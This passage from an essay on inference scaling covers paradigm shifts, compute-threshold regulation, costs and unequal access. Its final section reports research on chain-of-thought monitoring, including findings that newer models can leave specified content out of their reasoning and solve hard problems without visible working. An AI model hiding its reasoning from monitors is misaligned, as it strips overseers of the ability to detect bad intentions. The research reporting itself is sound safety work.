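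### Do new paradigms arrive when old ones stop scaling?

Alexander's last argument, which doesn't depend on Lindy's Law, is that new paradigms have let scaling continue after an old one stopped turning scale into results efficiently. He thinks companies won't risk switching paradigms while language models keep improving. If the models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try ideas they already have, and then progress at the old rate.

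If this is right, it undercuts his own calculation. The wait for a successor would depend on when language models stop improving, and the transformer's age would be only a rough guide to when that happens. A new paradigm within three years would mean that language models had stopped improving.

The history of o1 supports only part of the argument. OpenAI had another method ready when larger pretraining runs became less rewarding. But Ord notes that OpenAI announced o1 just before the reports of those difficulties. The project also followed years of research, so OpenAI had taken the risk while pretraining was still working. Pretraining later resumed, and RL was added to it instead of replacing it.

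Older cases are less encouraging. On Alexander's own list, 43 years separate the multi-layer perceptron from modern deep learning. He could reply that the field was tiny then and had little computing power to scale. The airspeed record, from his other essay, is a harder case. Propellers gave way to jets, and each technology took over when the previous one reached its limits, until the record stopped at about 3,500 kilometers an hour. Alexander attributes this to a lack of economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. AI companies have far more reason to continue, but a long stall could scare off the investors needed to fund the next attempt.

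### Rules based on training compute

The word "paradigm" is less useful to governments than to forecasters. Governments care about when companies use the compute. When Ord's report came out in October 2025, the EU AI Act placed extra requirements on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 used a threshold of 10^26, together with a revenue threshold. The US government had already rescinded an executive order that also used 10^26.

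These thresholds let regulators single out a few powerful models without testing every model, but inference-time compute weakens the connection between training compute and ability. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. He cites an estimate that ten times more inference improves performance as much as three to ten times more pretraining. By that estimate, 10,000 times more inference would match about 80 to 10,000 times more pretraining. The model could then perform like one trained with about 10^26 to 10^28 operations, unless its gains leveled off first, which Ord says often happens.

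Someone who wants to misuse a model may need only a few very good answers, for example about chemical weapons, and so can afford far more inference per question than a company could offer to every customer. A training threshold is therefore least reliable for some of the uses that worry regulators most.

The compute a developer uses to generate attempts during RL training counts towards the EU threshold, so more RL pushes more models above it. However, the Act requires oversight only once a model is on the EU market, so a company could use a much stronger model internally without outsiders knowing.

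In February 2025, Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a rapid shift to inference would "derail" governance based on thresholds. By October he thought it would only complicate such rules. He didn't recommend abandoning them, since models with a lot of training compute also benefit from longer thinking and are still likely to be the most capable. The recovery of pretraining in 2026 strengthens the case for keeping them, because his main scenario assumed that pretrained models would stay near GPT-5's level or improve only slowly.

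Regulators can also adapt. The EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference compute into account, and the Act lets the EU's AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. According to Ord, SB 53 doesn't allow California to switch to a capability test. Regulators could also set a lower threshold for models built to think for a long time, but this would complicate the rules.

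### Who pays, and who gets access

If a model needs 100 times more inference to reach a given level of ability, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. The first AI that can do a job as well as a person might therefore cost more than the person. Ord sees an advantage in this, since policymakers and safety researchers could study such systems before they transformed the economy. Stolen or openly published models would also matter somewhat less, because whoever had them would still have to pay to run them.

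The shift also changes competition between companies. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training and answers 100 billion queries at a cost of 0.1 cents each. Its average cost is 1.1 cents per query. A rival with the same training costs and a tenth of the queries pays 10.1 cents, about nine times as much. If longer thinking raises the cost of answering each query to 3 cents, the averages become 4 cents and 13 cents, and the rival pays only about three times as much. Smaller companies may find it easier to compete when more of the cost comes from answering queries.

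Access to AI, on the other hand, becomes less equal among users. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a bum on the corner drink the same Coke. Ord thought this kind of equality was over for AI, because OpenAI was introducing a tier that cost ten times as much. Even if prices keep falling, people who can pay for more inference-time compute will still get better answers to the hardest questions than people who can't.

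These effects depend on companies using the extra inference to serve customers. Companies can also use it in training, by having a model think for a long time and then training a new model to give the same answers directly, which moves the cost back into development. Repeating this process worked for AlphaGo Zero, but as of October 2025 Ord had seen no company do it successfully with language models.

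### Readable reasoning

Reasoning models also brought an unexpected benefit, because people could read much of their reasoning and look for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this a "unique opportunity" for safety but warned that it might be fragile. In March 2026 it still looked fairly robust, since OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models had trouble controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. By November, Wang and colleagues had found that RL and training on model-generated data can increase this control. In December the UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had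 expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.
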